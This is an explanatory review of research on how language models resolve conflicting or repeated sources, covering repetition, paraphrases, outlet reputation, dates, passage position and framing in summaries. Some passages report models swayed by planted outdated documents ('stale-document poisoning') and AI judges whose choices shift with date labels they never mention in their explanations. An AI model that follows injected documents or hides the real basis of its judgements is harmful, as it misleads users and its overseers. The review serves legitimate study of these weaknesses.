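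This is a very pure form of repetition bias. Earlier experiments had found that models follow the majority, but in such experiments each additional supporter usually brings additional text, so the models may have been responding partly to repeated words. The named source still had some influence, because repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table named a source.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the bias a little, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Retraining one small model worked better, as a later section describes.

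The experiment did not let the models reason before answering or describe the conflict. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" to the source test, most models still gave it little probability, although nothing in the tables showed which value was right. Without named sources, the option's average probability ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo-2 models to 59% in Qwen2.5-32B. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models. Only the source test included this option, so the shifts of 30 and 34 points come entirely from forced choices.

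### Paraphrases of one document

A search system could easily remove the repeated tables because they were identical, but rewritten copies are harder to detect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared rewritten copies with separate documents, using a new data set called GroupQA. It contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 passages from Google searches.

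Naphade first asked each model a question without any documents, then added up to ten texts that argued against its answer. In one condition these were distinct documents. In the other they were GPT-4o's rewordings of a single document. The results come from 200 questions:

| Model | Answers that changed: distinct documents | Answers that changed: paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
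|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one document overturned more answers than distinct documents did in all four models, but overturning an answer took fewer texts when the documents were distinct. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, distinct documents were more effective when the prompt contained only one or two texts, and paraphrases became more effective as the prompt grew.

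The difference in the number of texts may also come partly from how Naphade calculated the averages, which cover only questions on which the answer changed. The paraphrases changed some answers that the distinct documents did not, and these may have been harder to change. If the paraphrases in DeepSeek-R1-8B also changed every answer that the distinct documents changed, and needed no more texts to do it, then the additional answers would explain the whole gap between 1.52 and 2.01 if they took an average of 5.7 texts each.

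Repetition may not explain all of the paraphrases' higher success rate either. The data set has only about 4.6 documents per question on each side, so the supply of distinct documents could run out while paraphrases were still available. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, whereas the distinct documents came from ordinary web pages, most of which cited little evidence. Schuster and colleagues' result is easier to attribute to repetition because they repeated the same table without rewriting it. Still, both experiments found that models don't discount copies the way the earlier calculation on copied sources requires, and GroupQA extends this finding to text that a near-duplicate filter would probably miss.

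The effect weakened when the prompt already contained both sides. Naphade started some prompts with one document for each answer and then added more on one side. The models needed more texts to change their answers, and changed them less often. In Llama-3.1-70B, additional paraphrases lost influence faster than additional distinct documents. The smaller models were less consistent, and paraphrases sometimes still had more influence than distinct documents. Search results that include at least one page contradicting a much-copied claim may therefore give some protection against it.

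Asking a model which document swayed its answer is not a reliable way to detect the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would affect its answer most if it were missing, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, since each question had about nine documents.

Naphade also asked the models to reason step by step, and their probabilities barely changed. But the request came after the models had already answered, so this is a weak test of models that reason before answering.

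### Well-known outlets and the author's identity

Experiments with real outlets give a better idea of the effect of reputation. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark of media literacy, uses documents that GPT-4o wrote in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site, each labelled with a matching web address. The documents describe fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the prompt tells the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the share of questions on which a model failed to answer with Britannica's number.

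| Britannica against | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Fan fiction | 33.0% | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| A rant with no stated source | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which are reasoning models that work through a question in writing before they answer, did far better than the other two. This suggests that forced-choice tests without reasoning make newer models look worse at handling sources than they are.

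The models were better at comparing two sources than at rejecting one. When the only document with an answer was a piece of fan fiction, a 4chan post or an unattributed rant, GPT-4o and o3 repeated its claim at least 99% of the time, despite an instruction to say "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% to 71% of the time. When the models wrote summaries from one reliable and one unreliable document, o3 included material from the unreliable one in 41% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that the models could identify the better sources when asked, but often failed to act on that judgement.

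The scoring makes some models look worse than they are, because it counts an answer as wrong if it reports both numbers or says "I don't know". This is reasonable when Britannica contradicts a fan's short story, but when Wikipedia contradicts Reddit, a model that gives both figures and the source of each is arguably doing the better job.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 mostly small models two versions of a news story with the same content, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. That is not necessarily a mistake, because the name was the only useful information they had. Some of the preferences were also sensible. When shown research papers labelled with journal names, the models chose the *New England Journal of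 Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers.

Other source preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labeled by name, but 53% of the time when it was labeled by its X handle. In a test with real articles from a news aggregator, the outlet influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and instructions to disregard the outlet had little effect. A model may therefore prefer a copy of the dam entry on a famous site to the same text on an obscure one, even if the obscure site did the research.

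None of the stories in that experiment contradicted each other. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) didn't test contradictory passages either, but it shows how an author's stated nationality can affect models' agreement with a disputed claim. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, for 192,000 ratings in total. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%.

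Models agreed less with statements when the author was "a person from China", and the effect was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its ratings fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points on international politics was not statistically significant. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it came from "a person" and at 0% when it came from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to accept the One-China principle.

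This weighs evidence backwards. People have little reason to make false concessions to the other side, so a Morland newspaper that admits Port Sarn belongs to Velia deserves more weight than a Velian newspaper that says the same. But the ratings measured agreement with arguments, and a model might behave differently when choosing between two reports of a fact.

### Dates that count too much and too little

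Fang and colleagues tested whether invented dates change how models rank passages. Each model first ranked 100 passages by their relevance to a search query. The researchers then dated the passages, from 1926 for the top-ranked to 2025 for the lowest-ranked, and had the model rank them again. The dates carried no information, so they should not have affected the ranking. However, the average date in the top ten moved later by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.78 years (LLaMA3-8B), and one passage moved by 95 places.

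Ranking the passages purely by date would have moved the top ten's average year from 1930.5 to 2020.5, a shift of 90 years. The largest observed shift was 4.78 years, only about 5% of that, and equivalent to one passage moving from 58th place to 10th. The top ten also began with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make them newer on average. The experiment did not include a repeat ranking without dates, so it is unclear how much of the movement was noise.

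A second test by the same researchers is more convincing. They took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked four of the models to choose one. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The choice flipped in 9% of pairs with Qwen2.5-72B and 25% with LLaMA3-8B. The date matters as a tiebreaker between equally good passages, at least in models from 2024 or earlier. The task was to rank passages for relevance, so the results don't show which version a model would repeat in an answer.

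Models also respond to dates when they grade other models' work. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one of two answers as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels. The swap changed GPT-4o's rate of picking a given answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. For Gemini, the changes were 16 and 4 points. Neither model ever mentioned the labels when explaining its choices.

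Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that models often follow outdated documents, which is evidence against a simple preference for newer text. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then added one document with the old guidance. Even without an instruction to follow the document, Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 30%.

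These rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that obeys this instruction is partly doing what the user asked, so the rates without it measure the problem better. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model, although the standard prompt in this benchmark includes that instruction.

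The researchers then tested whether dates could prevent the error. They asked about each of 50 documents as of two dates, one while the guidance was in force and one after its withdrawal, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. If the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a table did. Smaller models improved less.

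Taken together, the two findings on dates suggest that models use dates to compare passages but don't reliably work out that a passage has expired. Fang and colleagues gave the models several dated passages, so a newer date could help the models favor one passage over another. Ahmed and colleagues gave them a single old document with no newer one to compare it to, and the old date was not enough to make the models reject it. An encyclopedia that marks an entry "superseded in 2020" would therefore help large models more than one that only prints "1985" at the top.

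A benchmark with real successive versions gave a similar result. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, where later official documents replace earlier ones. The models were much better at finding the version in force on a given date than at rejecting the versions that were not.

### Early and late passages

Some studies find that models favour passages near the start of the prompt, while others find that they favour those near the end. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias towards earlier evidence in summaries. In GroupQA, models kept their original answer more often when the document that supported it came first, though for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was only 3.5 percentage points. In the earlier result from *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, by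 contrast, coming last helped the newer source.

*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) helps explain the disagreement because it varies the position of the whole group of passages as well as the order within it. Kurfalı and Östling inserted three contradictory sentences, such as ones naming different capitals for an invented country, into up to 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. They recorded which answer was most likely under each of eight open models.

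They reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of a model choosing one sentence by the odds of it choosing another. A ratio of 1 means that position made no difference. When the three sentences stood near the start of the text, spaced at intervals of 5% of its length, the odds ratio for the last sentence against the first was about 2.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the same spacing near the end of the text, it was about 14. In Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 0.11, a strong pull towards the first sentence, to 1.3. All eight models shifted in this direction. (These ratios combine the separate effects that the researchers estimated for order and layout.)

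The last of three contradictory passages can still be far from the end of the prompt. An experimenter may find a preference for the first passage if pages of other text follow the three, and for the last passage if the question comes directly after them.

The position of the question may also matter. Kurfalı and Östling put it after the text, so late passages were closest to it, while Naphade put it before the documents, so the first document was closest. A tendency to favour whatever is nearest the question would explain both results, but neither study tested this directly. A bias towards early evidence in summaries is a separate issue, because it concerns how much of a long text each source influenced, while the other experiments looked at a single answer.

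Models also differ in ways that none of this explains. Qwen2.5-32B favoured the last sentence in both layouts. The invented names also affected the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, under the study's baseline conditions, the odds of choosing "Zequarith" were less than a tenth of the odds of choosing "Dralveth". If a study doesn't rotate its answers among positions, it could mistake a model's preference for a particular word for a position effect.

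### Does frequency or recency win?

Repetition outweighed source credibility in every model that Schuster and colleagues tested, but whether it outweighs recency depends on the kind of recency.

The best evidence on recency of position again comes from Kurfalı and Östling, who varied both the order of the sentences and the number of copies. Repeating a sentence made all eight models more likely to choose it, but not in proportion to the number of copies. In Llama-3.3-70B, five copies had less effect than two under the baseline conditions. The table uses their estimates to compare an early sentence that appears five times with a late sentence that appears once. It gives the odds of choosing each, relative to an early sentence that appears once, when all the sentences are near the end of the text.

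| Model | Early sentence, five copies | Last sentence, one copy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.2 | 10 | Last |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 2.7 | Repeated |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.3 | 10 | Last |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 7.8 | Repeated |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 41 | Last |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 77 | Last |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 14 | Repeated |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 1.3 | Repeated |

Repetition has the stronger effect in four of the eight models, and in six when the sentences are near the start of the text with the same spacing. Each figure is the product of several estimates, some of which are not statistically significant, so narrow differences such as 7.3 against 10 mean little. But the large gaps in Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.2-3B show that one well-placed passage can outweigh five copies.

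Repetition and position can also work together. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a speaker in a dialogue stated a preference, later changed it, and in some versions mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference in 75.5% to 94.5% of dialogues with this second mention. The rate was 16% when the second mention was absent and another topic was updated just before the question. The second mention both repeated the old preference and put it last, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the answers may not be errors, since a speaker who returns to an old preference may have changed their mind again. When the text explicitly marked the second mention as historical, the rate fell to 25.5%.

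No published experiment appears to vary both the number of copies and the dates of contradictory passages. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* found that most models followed a stated date more consistently than a stated level of reliability. So dates and copies can each outweigh a source's credibility, but this evidence doesn't show which has more influence when they conflict.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) is the closest study to this question and provides the best evidence on current models. It gave 13 models scenarios in which sources disagreed about something like a schedule or a person's location. It changed one cue at a time and measured how many percentage points the models' choices moved. One change swapped the sources' records of past accuracy. Another varied whether matching reports came from independent observations or from a single observation that other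 people had passed on. A third changed the times of the reported events, and a fourth changed the order of the text.

| Model | Source's record | Independence | Time of event | Order of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
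| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record at least 98% of the time, but swapping the records reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. The gap between recognizing a good source and relying on it, which appeared in the SMeL test, also appears in these results from 2026 models.

The order of the text had little effect on most of these models, but it shifted the choices of some older and smaller ones by around 40 points, in opposite directions. The 2025 results on position may therefore not apply to current systems, although position may matter more in long documents, which these scenarios were not. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports were independent, a distinction that the models in the repetition experiments missed. GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores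 copying, because the test of independence also varied the sources' records, and a model that always follows the better record can't respond to anything else.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of repeated reports and of time separately, and their models also had to choose one side. Time in their scenarios is when an event happened, not when someone published the report, so even a test that combined the two would not cover an old encyclopedia entry with many copies.

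A simple, direct test would put between one and ten copies of a 1985 page that gives a figure of 4,000 in the prompt, along with a single 2020 page that gives 14,000, in random order. The dates would be swapped in half the trials, and the model would be allowed to report both figures. The experiment would also need both facts that change, such as a town's mayor, and facts that don't, such as a date of birth, because the model should prefer the newer page only for facts that change.

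## Experiments that change the wording but not the facts

Researchers can't measure the effect of reframing by counting wrong answers, because the facts stay the same. They have to look for other changes in the model's output, which are easy to confuse with one another. A loaded word like "uprooted" may change the model's judgement, such as how harmful it rates the Ostrel Dam. The word may also reappear in the model's answer, or the answer may have a slant that none of its sources had.

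A model adopts a frame when it repeats a source's slanted wording as its own, as in "the dam uprooted 4,000 villagers". It resists the frame when it chooses a plainer word, such as "moved", or attributes the loaded word to the people who use it. It adds a frame when it supplies a slant that no source contains, such as by calling the dam "a triumph of engineering". A model's judgement and wording can change separately. After reading "uprooted", a model may rate the dam as more harmful but still write "moved", or copy "uprooted" without changing its rating.

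### Judgements of reworded headlines and claims

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, used news headlines to test models' judgement. They first sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines into five levels of framing strength. About 7% of those from the state news agency Xinhua fell into the two strongest levels, compared with 17% from the regional site Jingchu Net. These figures show only how common strongly framed headlines are. The experiment on models used a much smaller set of 30 real events, 30 invented ones and 29 pairs of published headlines.

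For each event, the researchers wrote a neutral headline and four reworded ones. Four Chinese models (versions of DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) then rated the event's severity on a five-point scale. Emotional wording raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with the neutral headline, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

The emotional headlines also gave an approximate number, so the information in them differed slightly. In the published pairs, the manipulative headline raised severity ratings by less, 0.19 to 0.54 points. The models rated the emotional, negative and positive headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a headline with a loaded verb may well be more misleading.

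Adding the article body reduced the effect on severity by between 54% (MiMo) and 80% (Dots), but some effect remained in every model. If those reductions apply to the emotional headlines, MiMo's shift would fall from 0.76 points to about 0.35, and Dots's from 0.88 to about 0.18. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals for these differences. Still, the result suggests that a loaded opening sentence affects a model more when a search returns only that sentence than when the model has the whole entry.

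In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) took 191,817 individual claims that people had checked against Wikipedia and had a language model rewrite each one with an appeal to authority, consensus, emotion, sensation or prestige. A second model rejected about 8% of the rewritten claims for changing what the original asserted.

The table shows how likely Llama-3.1-8B considered false claims to be true, after ordinary fine-tuning on the task.

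| Wording of the false claim | Average probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.529 |
| Authority | 0.569 |
| Consensus | 0.618 |
| Emotion | 0.592 |
| Prestige | 0.495 |
| Sensation | 0.431 |

The phrase "It is widely acknowledged that" made the model more likely to judge false claims true, while breathless wording made it less likely to. But the model's balanced accuracy was only 54%, against 50% for guessing, so the wording was affecting a model that could barely tell true claims from false ones. The reworded claims also may not have been fully equivalent to the originals. One sample rewording of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" gives his birthplace as Texas and drops Dallas. Dropping the city could make a false claim true if the city was the error.

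The researchers mainly tried to make models more likely to accept false claims with one kind of wording by reducing the training penalty for accepting those claims. When they targeted appeals to authority, the model's belief in false claims rose by about five points for all six wordings, so the change was hardly specific to authority.

### Ways of stating a false belief

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. They generated 65,778 statements from 3,462 facts and tested 18 models, of which they analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. After each statement, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true one. It counted as following the statement only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.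 The context-following rate is

*C* / (*C* + *M*),

where *C* is the number of cases in which the model followed the statement and *M* the number in which it kept to the correct answer. The researchers left out inconsistent answers.

On average across the models, the most persuasive forms included speaking as if to a child, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority. Counterfactuals, questions, hedged statements and reports of what someone else believes were the least persuasive.

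Much of this ranking is reasonable. Someone who says "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is not claiming that the brother is right, so a model should give the sentence less weight than a direct statement. The formal and child-directed sentences are better evidence of sensitivity to style, because they make the same claim as a plain one. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false statements less often than smaller ones. Training models to follow instructions usually had the same effect, though it made Qwen3-8B follow false statements more often.

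An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that style mattered little. The researchers gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web paragraph for each answer. They measured each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer, before and after editing the paragraphs. Stylistic changes such as adding scientific references had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

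Those models date from 2023, but the results may also differ because Wan and colleagues used paragraphs that varied in relevance, while every statement in the later experiment addressed the question directly. Near-duplicates are almost equally relevant to any question, so a model can't use relevance to choose between them, and style may matter more.

The user's question can also be worded in a way that favors an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tests nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, with phrasings or premises that hint at an answer. Models that were accurate on average for each phrasing could still change their answers from one phrasing to another. An experiment on reframed sources therefore needs a neutral question. Otherwise, a loaded word in the answer may have come from the question rather than the sources.

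### Tone lost and gained in summaries

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing. For the reviews, the framing changed in 14.5% to 16% of summaries from three models and 34.5% of those from Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%.

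These totals combine summaries that lost a positive or negative tone, summaries that gained one, and summaries that reversed it. Adding up the study's detailed figures gives a separate total for each group.

| Model | Reviews: lost | Reviews: gained | Reviews: reversed | Interviews: lost | Interviews: gained | Interviews: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
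| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-mini's high total for reviews comes mostly from making praise sound neutral. In the interviews, every model gave a positive or negative tone to about one source in ten that GPT-4o-mini had labelled neutral.

The labels aren't reliable enough to take the totals at face value. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. Each comparison needs two labels, one for the source and one for the summary. If the judge made independent errors on 8% of texts, and the two wrong labels were equally likely, the source and summary would receive different labels with probability

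1 − 0.92² − 0.08²/2 ≈ 0.15,

even if no summary changed the tone. That is about the rate reported for three of the four models. The real error rate is probably lower, since a text and its summary tend to be ambiguous in the same way, and some reviewers give stars that don't match their words. But the study can't establish that these three models reframed 15% of reviews. Phi-3-mini's 34.5% is too high to explain this way.

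Tone is also only a rough measure of framing. In one example, a reviewer praised a tablet, listed its faults and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, although the summary mentioned the praise, the faults and the return. A model could also change the framing without changing the tone, for example by replacing "Port Sarn in Velia" with "Port Sarn in Morland".

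### Whether a summary has a frame, and where it came from

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tried to measure framing directly in 15,499 summaries of BBC articles. The summaries came from 27 systems, most of them now old. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary pushed the reader towards one interpretation, for example through emphasis, omission or evaluative wording. A linguist labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert on the difficult ones. Cohen's kappa between the votes and the expert labels was 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

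When the three models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When they voted "not framed", the experts still found framing in 16.3% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals. If the models call a share *j* of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is

0.778*j* + 0.163(1 − *j*) = 0.163 + 0.615*j*.

A system with no votes for "framed" would therefore still get a rate of 16.3%, and no system could exceed 77.8%. The correction also assumes that the voting models make the same errors for every system, including other OpenAI models.

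By this measure, human-written summaries were framed for about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did on health and science. Length may explain some of this, because framed summaries tended to be longer, and a longer text has more room to add an interpretation.

The voting models labelled the summary without comparing it with the article, so they could not tell whether the system took a frame from the article or added it. In one pair, the human summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the system's summary refers to a "growing scandal". The system adopted that frame if the BBC's article used the phrase, but may have added it if the article did not.

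In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) asked eight media experts to rate how well Llama-3-70B's summaries of 24 news articles, written under five different prompts, preserved the articles' moral framing. The experts explained why they rated some summaries higher than others, and the researchers sorted these explanations into categories.

| Prompt | Framing lost | Framing modified | Framing added |
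|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the article | 57.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 34.7% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| List its moral words first, then preserve them | 21.3% | 2.1% | 23.4% |
| Preserve the moral words that people marked | 41.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Preserve the moral words that a trained classifier marked | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

The percentages are shares of the labels for each prompt, not of the summaries, and 24 articles is a small sample. Still, the results suggest a real difficulty, because a plain request mostly lost the moral framing, while asking the model to preserve it made the experts more likely to complain that the model had moralized about neutral material. The classifier avoided both problems in this test.

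Liscio and colleagues treat lost framing as a failure because it removes something the journalist chose to convey. A Wikipedia editor might welcome the loss if the loaded word was the journalist's own, but not if it came from one side of a dispute the article was reporting. Quoting such a word preserves it without endorsing it. On average, the articles contained 4.3 quotations and the plain summaries contained 1.2. The summaries from the three prompts with word lists averaged between 3.3 and 4.0.

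Whether a model adopts a frame can also depend on its instructions. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) uses one prompt with instructions to write in "a factual and neutral tone" and another with instructions to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself", so a model that adopts a frame under the second prompt is only following instructions.

### Undoing a frame

Asking a model for neutral text may not be enough to remove a source's framing. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a language model write nine slanted versions of each of 60 news articles while keeping the facts. Some versions used more evaluative words. Others made a different person or group the subject of the sentences, or moved information up or down the article. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then received one version at a time, without the original, and had to identify the framing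 and rewrite the text with as little framing as possible.

The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving facts, but they reversed only 4.4% to 6.8% of the slanted edits. Even when models had correctly identified both the type of framing and whom it favoured, they reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%). The models were also poor at detecting framing. Kimi-K2.6 identified it correctly most often, but it also reported framing in 75% of the unaltered articles.

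The low reversal rates probably overstate the failure. Changes in the order of information were the hardest to undo, with 1.2% to 3.8% reversed, but a reordered article contains no record of its original order. It is also unclear whether Liu's definition of a reversed edit covers a third wording. If the edit changed "relocated" to "uprooted" and the model wrote "moved", the slant would be gone even though the original word had not returned. A model given both versions could at least identify which words differed.

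### Arguments on contested issues

In real disputes, people usually change the facts they mention as well as the words. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured how far arguments from such disputes move a model's stance. They took arguments on 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon site and asked models neutrally worded questions with two possible positions. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, and four more answered those on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

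Some shifts were very large. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in all its answers when it saw only opposing arguments. Adding one supporting argument cut the share of opposing answers to 6.7%.

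The researchers combined the results into an open-mindedness score for each issue,

(100/9) × Σ *w* |*p* − *p*₀|,

where *p*₀ is the share of answers with the model's most common stance when the prompt has no arguments, and *p* is the corresponding share once it has them. The sum includes only cases in which the majority stance flips. The weight *w* is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one and 3 for equal numbers. In the researchers' example, the share of answers in favour falls from 0.67 to 0.14 after three arguments against and one for. This adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

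Averaged over all 107 issues, the scores ran from 5.2 to 7.1 out of 100. These low scores can hide large shifts, because the score ignores any shift that doesn't change the majority, such as a fall in support from 95% to 55%. The score also gives the most weight to flips after balanced arguments, when a model arguably has the least reason to change its stance. Triedman and Shmatikov don't claim that a higher score is better.

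Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose a position when the prompt contained no arguments. On gun control, it declined 83% of the time. It stopped declining when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. A chatbot that declines to choose a position in a test without sources could therefore choose one once it can search the web.

These results are weak evidence about framing in the narrow sense, because the arguments gave the models new information. Changing "relocated" to "uprooted" gives a model much less new information, so it would probably shift the model's stance less.

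### Two framings side by side

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models by asking for a single summary of each group of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models tended to underrepresent centrist content and overrepresent partisan content, and the order of the articles made no significant difference. Prompts that asked for fairness changed the overall political balance but had little effect on how closely a summary matched its sources' tone towards the most frequently mentioned people and organizations. Those prompts also made the models leave out more of the names in the sources.

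Automatic classifiers scored the summaries. Each source article got its political label from its publisher's rating, so a neutral report in a partisan newspaper counted as partisan. The articles also had different authors and different facts, so they were not near-duplicates.

None of these studies gave a model two near-duplicates that differed only in framing, so the evidence on that case is indirect. An example shows what a test would have to detect. Suppose a model has to summarize the original sentence about the Ostrel Dam together with the version that has "uprooted" instead of "relocated". It could write either of these summaries:

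- **Unmarked:** "The Ostrel Dam, completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital but uprooted 4,000 villagers."
- **Attributed:** "The Ostrel Dam, completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital, and 4,000 villagers moved. One encyclopedia's editors call this a relocation, while another's call it an uprooting."

The unattributed summary uses the framing of the version with "uprooted" and omits the difference between the sources. It also adds a little framing found in neither source, because "but" presents the move as a drawback to weigh against the electricity, while both passages use "and". Writing "relocated" without attribution would also adopt one source's framing, though a milder one that fewer readers would notice. The attributed summary avoids adopting either frame and shows that the editors chose different words.

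Existing measures could easily miss this. Liscio and colleagues' automatic count of preserved moral words would treat the two summaries alike if "uprooted" and "uprooting" counted as the same word. A judge that sees only the summary might label both as framed because both contain a loaded term. A label for tone might separate them, but it would not show whether the model had attributed anything. The scorer needs both passages and has to check to whom, if anyone, each summary attributes the word "uprooted".

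## Rival sources in deployed chatbots

In January 2026, reporters at the Guardian asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia in its answers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. ChatGPT was then running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could search the web. A test like this shows what users receive, but the tester has little control over what the model reads.

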